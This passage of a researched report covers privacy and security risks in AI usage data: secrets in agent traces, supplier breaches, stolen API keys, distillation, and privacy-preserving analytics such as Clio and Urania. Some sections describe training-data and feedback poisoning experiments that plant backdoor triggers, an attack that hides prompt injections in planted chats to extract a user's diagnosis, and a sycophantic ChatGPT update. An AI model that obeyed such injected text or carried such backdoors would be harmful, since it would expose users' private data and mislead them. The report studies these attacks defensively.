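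Earlier in 2026, hkalice independently examined one version of Warp's Windows software and reported, in *blind spot warp terminal network monitor*, that Warp's network logs contained authentication tokens and fixed user identifiers. This does not show what the vendor was storing in October, but it is a reason not to assume that Warp's technical records were free of secrets.

### Why agent traces contain secrets

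An agent often needs credentials to do its job, and its trace records what it sees. Suppose Marcus, who manages the hospital's OpenAI account, asks a coding agent to find out why the payroll export has stopped working. The agent opens a settings file to find the database address, and the file also contains the password. When the agent runs the export again, the connection error includes the password. The agent then copies the password into a test script.

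The password is now in three parts of the trace, although Marcus never typed it and might have followed every warning about not pasting secrets into a chatbot. If the AI company keeps the trace for training and shares it with a supplier, anyone who steals the supplier's copy may be able to open the payroll database.

Ordinary chats contain secrets mainly when someone chooses to paste them in, as Notion's customers probably did. Agents come across secrets while doing other work, and they record them in forms that are hard to search. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents had left more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A program that searches text for passwords would not find one in a screenshot unless it first converted the image to text.

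Error records can contain secrets too. A note by Foma (2026), an AI agent with its own blog, describes a public warning about Hermes, an open-source agent. When a request failed, Hermes saved a copy of the whole request for debugging, including the token that authorised it. Users could export their Hermes profile to share it. The export tool left out obvious files such as saved passwords and chat logs, but the error records were not on its exclusion list, so the export included the tokens.

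### Redaction at capture and scanning afterwards

A company can use redaction at capture, which removes a secret before software writes the trace to disk. In Marcus's case, the program that runs the agent's commands could replace the password with "[database password]" in every result before saving it. If the program has already loaded the password from a protected store, it can search for that exact text and catch even a weak password such as "autumn26", which looks like an ordinary word.

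Scanning afterwards means searching records the company has already stored. A scanner usually looks for patterns, because it isn't given the secrets in advance. Many API keys are easy to find because they start with fixed letters or have a fixed length, but "autumn26" has no such pattern. A thief or supplier may also copy a record before the company scans it.

Even a few missed credentials are a risk, which is a reason to remove secrets early. Suppose a store of traces contains 1,000 credentials and a scanner finds 99% of them. If each of the ten it misses independently has a one in five chance of still working, a thief has about an 89% chance of getting at least one working credential. Cursor's case shows how much damage a small number of credentials can cause.

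Foma argues that the problem has to be fixed when data is captured. The note supports this with a test in which a fake token was planted in a Hermes error record. An investigation tool that read the record directly from disk copied the token in full, because Hermes removed secrets only when a user exported a profile. The test is small, but anyone could repeat it, and it shows why protecting one route out of a data store leaves the others open. In November the developers changed Hermes to remove secrets before it writes the error record.

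Claude Code redacts at a later stage. According to Foma, it removes recognisable keys and tokens from a transcript attached to feedback before uploading it, but leaves the session log on the user's computer unredacted. This protects Anthropic's copy better than the user's. Among many measures after its breach, Cursor added scanning to all its code repositories and extended it to other internal data.

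Scanning is still necessary because redaction at capture doesn't affect records already stored. The change to Hermes, for example, left existing error records as they were. A company can also run an improved scanner over the same store later and tell people which keys to replace. Redaction at capture can remove so much that engineers can't tell why a task failed. A sensible company would use both, with scanning as a check on how well the redaction worked.

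Keeping the secret away from the agent is a stronger protection. A separate program can hold the password, make the connection itself and return only the result. The agent then has no secret to record in its trace unless the result contains one, and nobody has to recognise a password to keep it out. This takes more work to set up than giving an agent access to everything on a programmer's computer, and it doesn't suit every task.

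### Where the thefts could have been stopped

The table shows measures that could have interrupted the Notion and Cursor thefts. Too little is known about Warp's records to include it.

| Measure | Notion's chats | Cursor's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing less | Classify each chat when it takes place and keep only the category | Share only the traces Fireworks needed at the time |
| Keeping data for less time | Delete files from Fireworks after each job | Delete traces after using them for training |
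| Redaction | Remove passwords and keys before sending chats | Remove credentials before saving traces |
| Limiting access | Keep Fireworks' development machines away from customer data | Use a key that expires and works only from Fireworks' network |
| Detection | Identify affected customers faster after the break-in | Raise an alarm when someone copies the bucket in bulk |

For Notion, the simplest remedy would have been to have Fireworks' copy of each chat deleted once Insights had the chat's category, because Insights had no obvious further use for the text. Cursor had a better reason to keep traces, since it could train on them more than once. But most were at least nine months old by October 2026, so Cursor had time to remove credentials from them. Cursor could also have limited the damage by regularly replacing its own credentials, so that any in the old traces would have stopped working.

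Limiting where a key works takes little effort but is less certain to work. After the breach, Cursor expanded network restrictions so that stolen credentials would not work outside their intended location. This would not have stopped the copying if the attacker had used the key from Fireworks' own machines. Cursor has not said where the attacker connected from.

Breaches are particularly hard to detect when the attacker uses a supplier's valid credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber also traced a breach to Fireworks. An attacker used the supplier's credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. An alert for an unusual amount of data might have caught the attacker, but an alert for unknown users would not have, because the credentials were genuine.

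Even quick detection may come too late to protect a stolen key. In two cases Read and McCarthy studied, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Cursor says its monitoring detected the intruder before the malicious extension appeared, which suggests the attacker stayed active while the company was cancelling credentials. A company has to know every system the stolen keys can open to shut out an intruder, and Cursor was still identifying those systems.

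David advises companies to practise cutting off a supplier quickly. Notion disconnected from Fireworks overnight, and Cursor moved all its model requests elsewhere. Both could do this because they had other ways to run their models or could do without a feature for a while. A smaller company that depends on one supplier might have to choose between leaving the connection open during an investigation and shutting down its own product.

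## 2025 to 2026: how usage data can be turned against models

Attackers can use usage data against AI models as well as their users. A thief who finds keys in the data can run models at someone else's expense, and criminals already run models on stolen keys on a large scale. Stored answers and agent traces could also help a rival train a copy of a model. AI companies have accused rivals of copying models using answers the rivals requested themselves, but copying from stolen records remains a conjecture. An outsider might also influence a model by adding false ratings or chats to the data it learns from, though the evidence for this comes from experiments.

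### Stolen access: observed

Security researchers call this theft of model access LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, describes several LLMjacking cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Some attacks cost the victim more than $100,000 in one day, and the total at some companies reached $1 million before they shut the attacker out, according to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

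Criminals resell much of this access. Google found that some groups specialise in breaking in, while others run "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A criminal supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, which cost one victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill, so Google is probably right that it can make a profit only with stolen keys.

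The trade was already under way between December 2025 and January 2026, when decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at exposed AI services, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. The attacks can also be much faster than the one that supplied Jet Night. In a May 2026 case studied by the security firm CrowdStrike, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026).

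A company that doesn't use AI can still be billed for it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several Mandiant cases in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services that the company had never activated.

The thieves in Google's cases mostly used stolen cloud credentials, and one group collected keys from public code repositories. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines another source, data that malware copied from people's computers. None of these sources is an AI service's log, but DeepSeek's open database and the chats stolen from Notion both contained API keys. A key works the same way wherever a thief finds it, so thieves will probably use keys from logs too.

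### The keys stored at OpenCode

In October 2026, a breach at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, showed the risk of a supplier storing its customers' API keys. Its optional online service, Console, lets a team save a key from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google so that members can use the models without seeing the key. This keeps careless members from leaking the key, but it also puts many teams' keys in one place.

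On the night of 16 October, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and that everyone affected had linked an outside provider, but it did not give the number of people. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenCode's founder had claimed about 13 million monthly users in July. That figure covers all of OpenCode, not just Console, so it cannot be used to estimate the number affected.

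The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) collected reports of losses. One user reported $281 of unauthorised use at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, and another reported losing $1,700. OpenCode told users only that their keys "may have been exposed". But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Says a Breach Hit 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), OpenAI said it would refund customers for credits used in the attack, which leaves little doubt that someone used stolen keys.

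Users needed a spending limit at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because a budget set in Console counts only the requests that pass through Console. Deleting a key from Console would not have stopped the thieves, because only the provider can cancel a key.

### Copying: observed with requested answers, conjectured with stolen records

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. The developer collects questions and the stronger model's answers. During training, the weaker model receives a question and the start of the answer, and the training software adjusts it to make the next word of that answer more likely. After many examples, the weaker model tends to answer new questions similarly to the stronger one.

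An agent trace can provide many such examples. Marcus's trace, for instance, pairs each error from the payroll export with what his agent tried next. A model trained on thousands of these traces could learn how to respond to errors as well as how to write code. A company's stored traces may also include reasoning that it does not show to customers, which would make them more useful than answers alone.

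But a thief gets only the questions people happened to ask, while a developer with access to the model can choose questions that test the abilities it wants to copy. Stolen records also go out of date. Most of the traces stolen from Cursor dated from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax's behaviour suggests that answers from the newest model are valuable for copying.

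Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. It does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it says the companies used services that resell access. Its evidence comes largely from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. The three companies had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

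Other US developers made similar accusations that month, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. They included OpenAI, which wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives about DeepSeek.

Distillation is a common and legitimate technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, so the dispute is over permission. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by writers who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it is not evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

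OpenCode called its breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Sceptics replied that it was an ordinary breach and that nobody had shown that the keys were used for distillation. Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, links this objection to a post by the X account natolambert.

OpenCode's explanation is plausible. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had said in September that companies copying its models gained access partly through harvested API keys. But resale would produce the same unexpected bills, and OpenCode has not explained why it blamed distillation, so the sceptics have the stronger case for now. The model providers may be able to settle the question, because the prompts sent with the stolen keys should show whether someone was systematically collecting answers. Even if OpenCode is right, the thieves would have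 used the keys to generate new answers rather than trained on stolen chats.

### Poisoning: shown in experiments

Many chatbots ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and AI companies use some of these ratings in training. A positive rating makes the model more likely to give similar answers, including to other users. This can cause problems even without an attacker. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that a version of ChatGPT had become sycophantic, or too eager to please, after an update.

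Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an attacker could use ratings to teach a model something false. They assumed the attacker could write prompts and rate answers but not write the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rates the answer up if the model chose the false statement and down if it chose the true one.

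They simulated this with 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary public dataset. They trained a model called Zephyr on the ratings, then tested it without the attacker's instructions. Zephyr has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

| False lesson | When the model had to choose between two answers | When it answered freely |
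|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag", exists | False choice rose from 5% to as much as 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | False choice rose from 34% to 81% | Little or no effect |
| Code that skips a security check on a website's identity | Unsafe choice rose to 53% | 60% of programs were unsafe |

The code result is the most worrying, because programmers let models write code freely and might not notice a missing check. The false facts were much less persistent. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the model gave false answers to only 16% of open questions. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in the main experiments, so a company that relied on such tests might miss the poisoning.

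The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. But a popular chatbot may collect millions of ratings, and the experiment does not show that 100 false ones would be enough to have the same effect at that scale.

A second common training method produced an effect of about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. This looks much weaker than the main results, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. They could not test commercial services' safeguards, which may discard suspicious ratings before training.

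### Two hundred and fifty documents

Outsiders might also influence a model through the text it learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues reported what was then the largest data-poisoning experiment. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

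Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, while 100 were too few. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

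Anyone can write 250 chats, so these results matter to companies that train on users' conversations. But a company may not train on every chat. If it randomly selected one chat in 1,000, an attacker would need to write about 250,000 chats to get 250 into the training data. Filters that remove gibberish or repeated text could raise that number further.

The experiments also did not include a finished commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive realistic safety training. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The experiments covered only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more poisoned data.

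A supplier with write access to training data could give an attacker a more direct way to poison it. If Fireworks had been able to write to Cursor's store as well as read it, the attacker could have added poisoned traces without getting them through a chatbot's selection process. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason to limit suppliers to read access.

### How the same records help defenders

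Usage records are also the main way to spot these attacks. *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) reports that some OpenCode users received alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode told them about the breach. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they thought the thieves had. In April 2026, OpenAI reportedly warned a customer of the hosting company Vercel about a leaked key nine days before Vercel announced a breach, although Trend Micro notes that this is based on one customer's report.

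A provider can notice much of this from the number, time and cost of requests, without reading anyone's prompts. Google recommends that companies also set spending caps, limit which models each key can use and investigate any AI services that nobody requested. A cap limits the loss even when nobody is monitoring usage, but it can interrupt a company's own product if demand suddenly rises.

Detecting distillation requires more information, because a large customer may also send thousands of similar requests. Anthropic has built software to recognise patterns typical of copying and shares technical signs of it with other AI companies and cloud providers, according to Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities*. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

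Anthropic also used request metadata to link one campaign to Moonshot's staff, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*. Such metadata is useful evidence against someone copying a model, but similar records could identify an ordinary customer who expected to stay anonymous.

A company could look for poisoned feedback by checking whether a group of accounts keeps rewarding the same unusual claim. A stable code for each account would be enough to run this check. Hillel and colleagues did not test it, so its effectiveness is unknown.

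Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the company can then inspect both the data and the trained model. If the company has already deleted the examples, it may still find the bad behaviour but have trouble tracing its cause. That is a reason to keep the small set of chats and ratings used in training until those checks are finished, but not to keep every conversation.

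## 2024 to 2026: studying use without exposing conversations

An AI company can learn how people use its chatbot without showing their conversations to advertisers, suppliers or most of its own staff. Changing a few settings would stop many of the leaks that researchers found in spring 2026. Since 2024, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also described systems in which software reads the chats and analysts see only descriptions or counts. These systems make the results safer to share, but most leave the original chats in the company's database.

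### Fixes that need no new technology

Jazlan and colleagues recommend changes that a chatbot company could make without giving up analytics or advertising. The table matches these changes with leaks that they or Bekos and colleagues observed.

| Change | Observed leak it would stop |
|---|---|
| Give every chat page the same neutral title | Kimi's conversation titles reaching Google's advertising service |
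| Remove chat identifiers and prompts from the page addresses that trackers receive | SeaArt sending chat identifiers to 12 outside destinations, and You.com sending Google whole prompts |
| Keep session replay off chat pages | Microsoft Clarity receiving conversation text from Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn |
| Mask messages and account details if the replay tool stays | The same text, with the user's name and email address |
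| Leave email and IP addresses out of error reports | Character.AI sending both to the error-monitoring firm Sentry |
| Look up places on the company's own server and send the map provider only coordinates | Genspark sending Google the user's exact words to display a map |

A neutral page title barely inconveniences users, because the sidebar can still show the real one. On Manus, though, the analytics tool Amplitude copied titles from the sidebar when users clicked on them, so Manus would have to mask those as well. Bekos and colleagues suggest making the titles themselves less specific. If Dana's chat were called "Workplace question", the title would reveal little wherever a tracker collected it, although Dana might have trouble finding the chat again.

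Companies need to check each supplier separately. Character.AI also sent users' email and IP addresses to Statsig, which it used to test features, and cleaning up its error reports would not have stopped that. Bekos and colleagues advise companies to test what happens when users reopen chats, click buttons and delete things.

These fixes reduce what outside firms receive. The AI company still has to study the chats to learn what people use its chatbot for.

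### Clio's descriptions of groups of chats

Anthropic's answer was a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, published in December 2024. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model reads each chat and answers a question such as "What is the user asking for?", leaving out names and other private details. For Dana, the answer might be "The user wants to know whether an employer can dismiss someone on medical leave."
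2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the answers whose numbers are close.
3. Clio drops any group with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, such as "Explain employment rights during illness".
5. Another model checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any that contain private information.

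Analysts then browse the descriptions, which Clio arranges from broad subjects to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 chats cost $48.81, so a company has no financial reason to have people read chats instead.

They tested the privacy of the results on 5,000 chats, using a model to score each text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the original chats scored 1 or 2, which they considered unacceptable. After the first step, the share fell to about 1.5%. None of the final descriptions scored below 4.

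These are good results, but a language model scored them, and it could miss the same details as the models that wrote the descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different steps may be related. The scoring model correctly judged 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples. The private examples in that set contained invented details such as names and addresses, so the result is weaker evidence that the model would notice a combination of ordinary facts that points to one person.

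The results also don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse. In those runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Anthropic has used these runs to find networks of automated accounts, including one producing spam for search engines. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that employees get no access to raw conversations when Clio is used for research, but the conversations remain in a restricted environment that a small number of staff can enter.

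### Outside researchers and an outside audit

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups use it: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says each group studied roughly 250,000 chats or coding sessions. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on its own servers and returned descriptions and counts. The Stanford group found that in more than half the chats, people were delegating work that affected others or was hard to undo, which page views and click counts could not have shown.

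Because researchers using this method cannot read the chats, they have trouble noticing when a question produces misleading answers. If a question asks the model to name a problem in every chat, the model will name one even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

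Anthropic also gave the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the specialists identified no users, but did link one group to a popular open-source project because the description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

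### An attack with planted chats

The Imperial team worked only from what Anthropic had published. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a more active attacker, who adds chats to the collection before Clio analyses it.

Suppose an attacker knows Dana's age, sex and one of her symptoms, and wants her diagnosis. If Clio's minimum group size is 50, the attacker writes 49 chats containing the known details, so that Clio will probably group them with Dana's. Each planted chat also contains a prompt injection, text that a model wrongly processes as an instruction, to make the model that describes the group include the disease. If Dana's chat joins the others, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes the description. Otherwise, Clio drops the group. The minimum size is meant to protect Dana, but it helps the attacker here because a published group must contain at least one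 chat that the attacker didn't write.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with 100 invented medical chats as targets and 1,000 real chats from a public dataset as the background. In their headline result, which used Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack extracted the disease in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision. With Claude models, it produced an answer for 17% of the targets, and every answer was correct.

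The attack became less effective as the collection grew. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the version with Claude models revealed the disease of 26% of targets in a collection of 1,000 chats, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000.

The most worrying result is that Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 descriptions Annamalai and colleagues ran it on, though they had extracted a disease from each. More than half got the top score of 5. The model's reasons included that the descriptions contained no names or locations, and that age and sex were common information. The check itself failed, so a larger collection of chats would not fix the problem.

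Anthropic considers planting chats possible but far too difficult for the reward, because it announces the dates a study covers only afterwards and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance.

Sampling is Anthropic's best defence. As with poisoned training data, the attacker would have to write many more chats than the attack needs, and could not control how many were selected. Sampling also protects Dana directly, because if Anthropic analysed one chat in 400, hers would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included, however many chats the attacker planted. The attack is therefore a poor way to learn a particular person's secret. It would suit an attacker who didn't mind whose secret they learned, but Annamalai and colleagues have not tested it on many targets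 at once.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a published result. The usual way to do this is to add random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two collections of chats that differ by a single chat, M is the method that turns a collection into a published result, and E is any set of possible results. Under the formula, adding or removing one chat can multiply the probability of a result in E by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy.

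Suppose 120 people, including Dana, asked about medical leave. The company adds noise to the count before publishing it, using an ε of 0.5 and a δ of zero. With the most common kind of noise, the published number will be within about six of the true one 95% of the time. Any particular number is at most 1.65 times as likely to be published with Dana's chat in the collection as without it. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that her chat was in the collection could end up at most 62% sure that it was.

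An error of six hardly matters in a count of 120 but makes a count of eight nearly useless, so differential privacy works best for common topics. A company can reduce the noise by raising ε, but the privacy guarantee soon becomes meaningless. The guarantee is that one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 72 billion when ε is 25.

### Urania and the loss of detail

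Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to do a job similar to Clio's with this kind of guarantee. It adds noise when it locates the groups and when it counts the chats in each. To find keywords, a model reads a sample of chats from each group and picks up to five words per chat from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the total for each word, then keeps the most frequent words. A model then writes the group's description from those words alone, so an instruction planted in a chat cannot directly reach the model writing the description.

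The descriptions lose detail as a result. Clio might describe Dana's group as "Explain employment rights during illness", while Urania might have to base its description on only the words "employment", "health" and "law". Knop and Liu (2025) report in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that stronger privacy settings produced fewer and less precise groups, which covered fewer topics. *SHIP* (2026) notes that most existing methods publish separate noisy counts for each attribute. These counts could show how many chats were in Spanish and how many were about health, but not how many were both.

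In one of Google's evaluations, language models acting as judges preferred Urania's descriptions to those from a simplified version of Clio up to 70% of the time. Knop and Liu suggest that general keywords made the descriptions more concise and focused. But the judges' preference doesn't show that the lost detail was unimportant, because a reader can prefer a description that leaves out something important.

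Google's own privacy test is also weak evidence. It measured how well an attack could detect whether a particular sensitive chat was in the collection. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the attack barely worked even on the simplified Clio, which is unprotected, its low score against Urania is little evidence that Urania's protection works.

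The attack with planted chats is a better test. When Annamalai and colleagues used it on Urania with an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases it named were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50, between 58% and 100% were correct. Both settings give much weaker privacy than a company should choose, and the researchers used them mainly for comparison with Clio's final check. Still, Knop and Liu overstate the guarantee when they say it makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data through prompt injection, because how much the model can reveal depends on ε. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both Urania and the attack, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as coming from a rival.

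Urania's guarantee also applies to each chat separately, not to all of a person's chats together. If Dana had ten chats about her illness, the limit of 1.65 in the earlier example would rise to about 148.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied it to chats in which people asked Google's Nano Banana model to create or edit images.

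### OpenAI's fixed labels

Annamalai and colleagues describe how OpenAI used software to sort messages into preset categories for its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. An internal tool first removed identifying details. Five classifiers based on language models then labelled the messages, each using its own list of up to 333 labels, so the study's researchers could count the labels without reading the messages. OpenAI published only results that combined data from at least 100 users.

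Fixed labels cannot contain Dana's name or diagnosis, so they are safer than open-ended descriptions. They are less useful for discovering unexpected uses, because a new kind of use has to fit an existing category.

Rare combinations of labels could still point to one person, and the 100-user minimum has the same weakness as Clio's. If an attacker created 99 accounts that fell into the same published group as Dana, with nobody else in it, the attacker could subtract those accounts' labels from the total and learn hers. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that such attacks are possible in principle, but they did not try one on OpenAI's system.

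### Processing in sealed hardware

Clio, Urania and OpenAI's classifiers process readable chats on the company's ordinary servers. A trusted execution environment prevents this by sealing off part of a computer's processor and memory. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains that data can be decrypted inside the sealed part while staying hidden from the machine's operating system, even if an intruder controls that system. The company running the machine should see only encrypted data going in and the approved result coming out.

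Google uses such hardware to study its Recorder app, which transcribes and summarises recordings on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, and Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* gives an outline. The phone selects the data to upload, encrypts it and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. The sealed hardware can decrypt the data only for those steps, and it releases only differentially private results. Here the guarantee covers everything a user contributes, which fixes the problem of Dana's ten chats.

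Outsiders can check the system through attestation. The hardware produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running, and a phone or an auditor can compare this with the fingerprint of the program they expect. Google has published its code so that people can inspect what the approved program does. Without the code, outsiders could confirm that the program had not changed, but not whether it had leaked data from the start.

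Companies also use sealed hardware to answer users' requests. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google's Private AI Compute handles tasks too demanding for a phone, and that Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing have similar aims. If Dana's chatbot worked this way, the company could run the model on her doctor's letter without its staff being able to read it.

Sealed hardware doesn't prevent every attack. InfoQ quotes a commenter who cited research papers on breaking into trusted execution environments and called the hardware's manufacturer an obvious risk. If the manufacturer lost control of its signing keys, a fake environment could pass attestation. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to tamper with it, or infer something from the timing of its work. An approved program with a bug would also pass attestation, because its fingerprint would match. The hardware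 also doesn't hide the size and timing of encrypted packets, from which an observer on Dana's Wi-Fi might guess her topic.

### Which threats each method answers

The table compares the methods by four ways someone might access Dana's chat. "Vendor" means a firm that receives usage data for analytics, and "host" means whoever runs the machines that process the chats.

| Method | Curious staff | Breached vendor | Court order | Breached host | Raw chats still stored? |
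|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration fixes | No help | Less to steal | No help | No help | Yes |
| Clio | Most staff see only descriptions | Helps if the vendor gets only descriptions | No help | No help | Yes |
| OpenAI's labels | Researchers see only counts | Helps if the vendor gets only counts | No help | No help | Yes |
| Urania | Analysts see only descriptions, with a limit on what these reveal | Helps if the vendor gets only descriptions | No help | No help | Yes |
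| Sealed hardware | Staff cannot read chats during processing | Helps if the vendor gets only results | Helps if the program keeps nothing | Intruder finds encrypted data unless the hardware fails | Depends on the program |

Where a company runs the analysis matters as much as the method. Notion's Insights feature sorted chats into categories, much as Clio does, but Notion sent the text to Fireworks, where thieves gained access to it. Anthropic runs Clio on its own servers, so using it does not give a supplier another copy. A company that must use a supplier could ask for sealed hardware and encrypt the files so that only the approved program could open them.

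None of the first four methods would have changed what OpenAI had to preserve in 2025, because the court order covered the chats themselves. Sealed hardware would help only if the company had no readable copy elsewhere. A chatbot that shows Dana her old conversations has to store them somewhere, and unless only her own devices hold the key, a court can make the company hand them over.

A company could protect users much better by deleting chats once it had analysed them. It could no longer investigate a result that looked wrong or ask new questions about the deleted chats, but it could ask those questions about new chats. Anthropic's outside researchers worked with chats from April and May 2026, and Anthropic published their first findings that August, so this kind of research does not require keeping conversations for five years.
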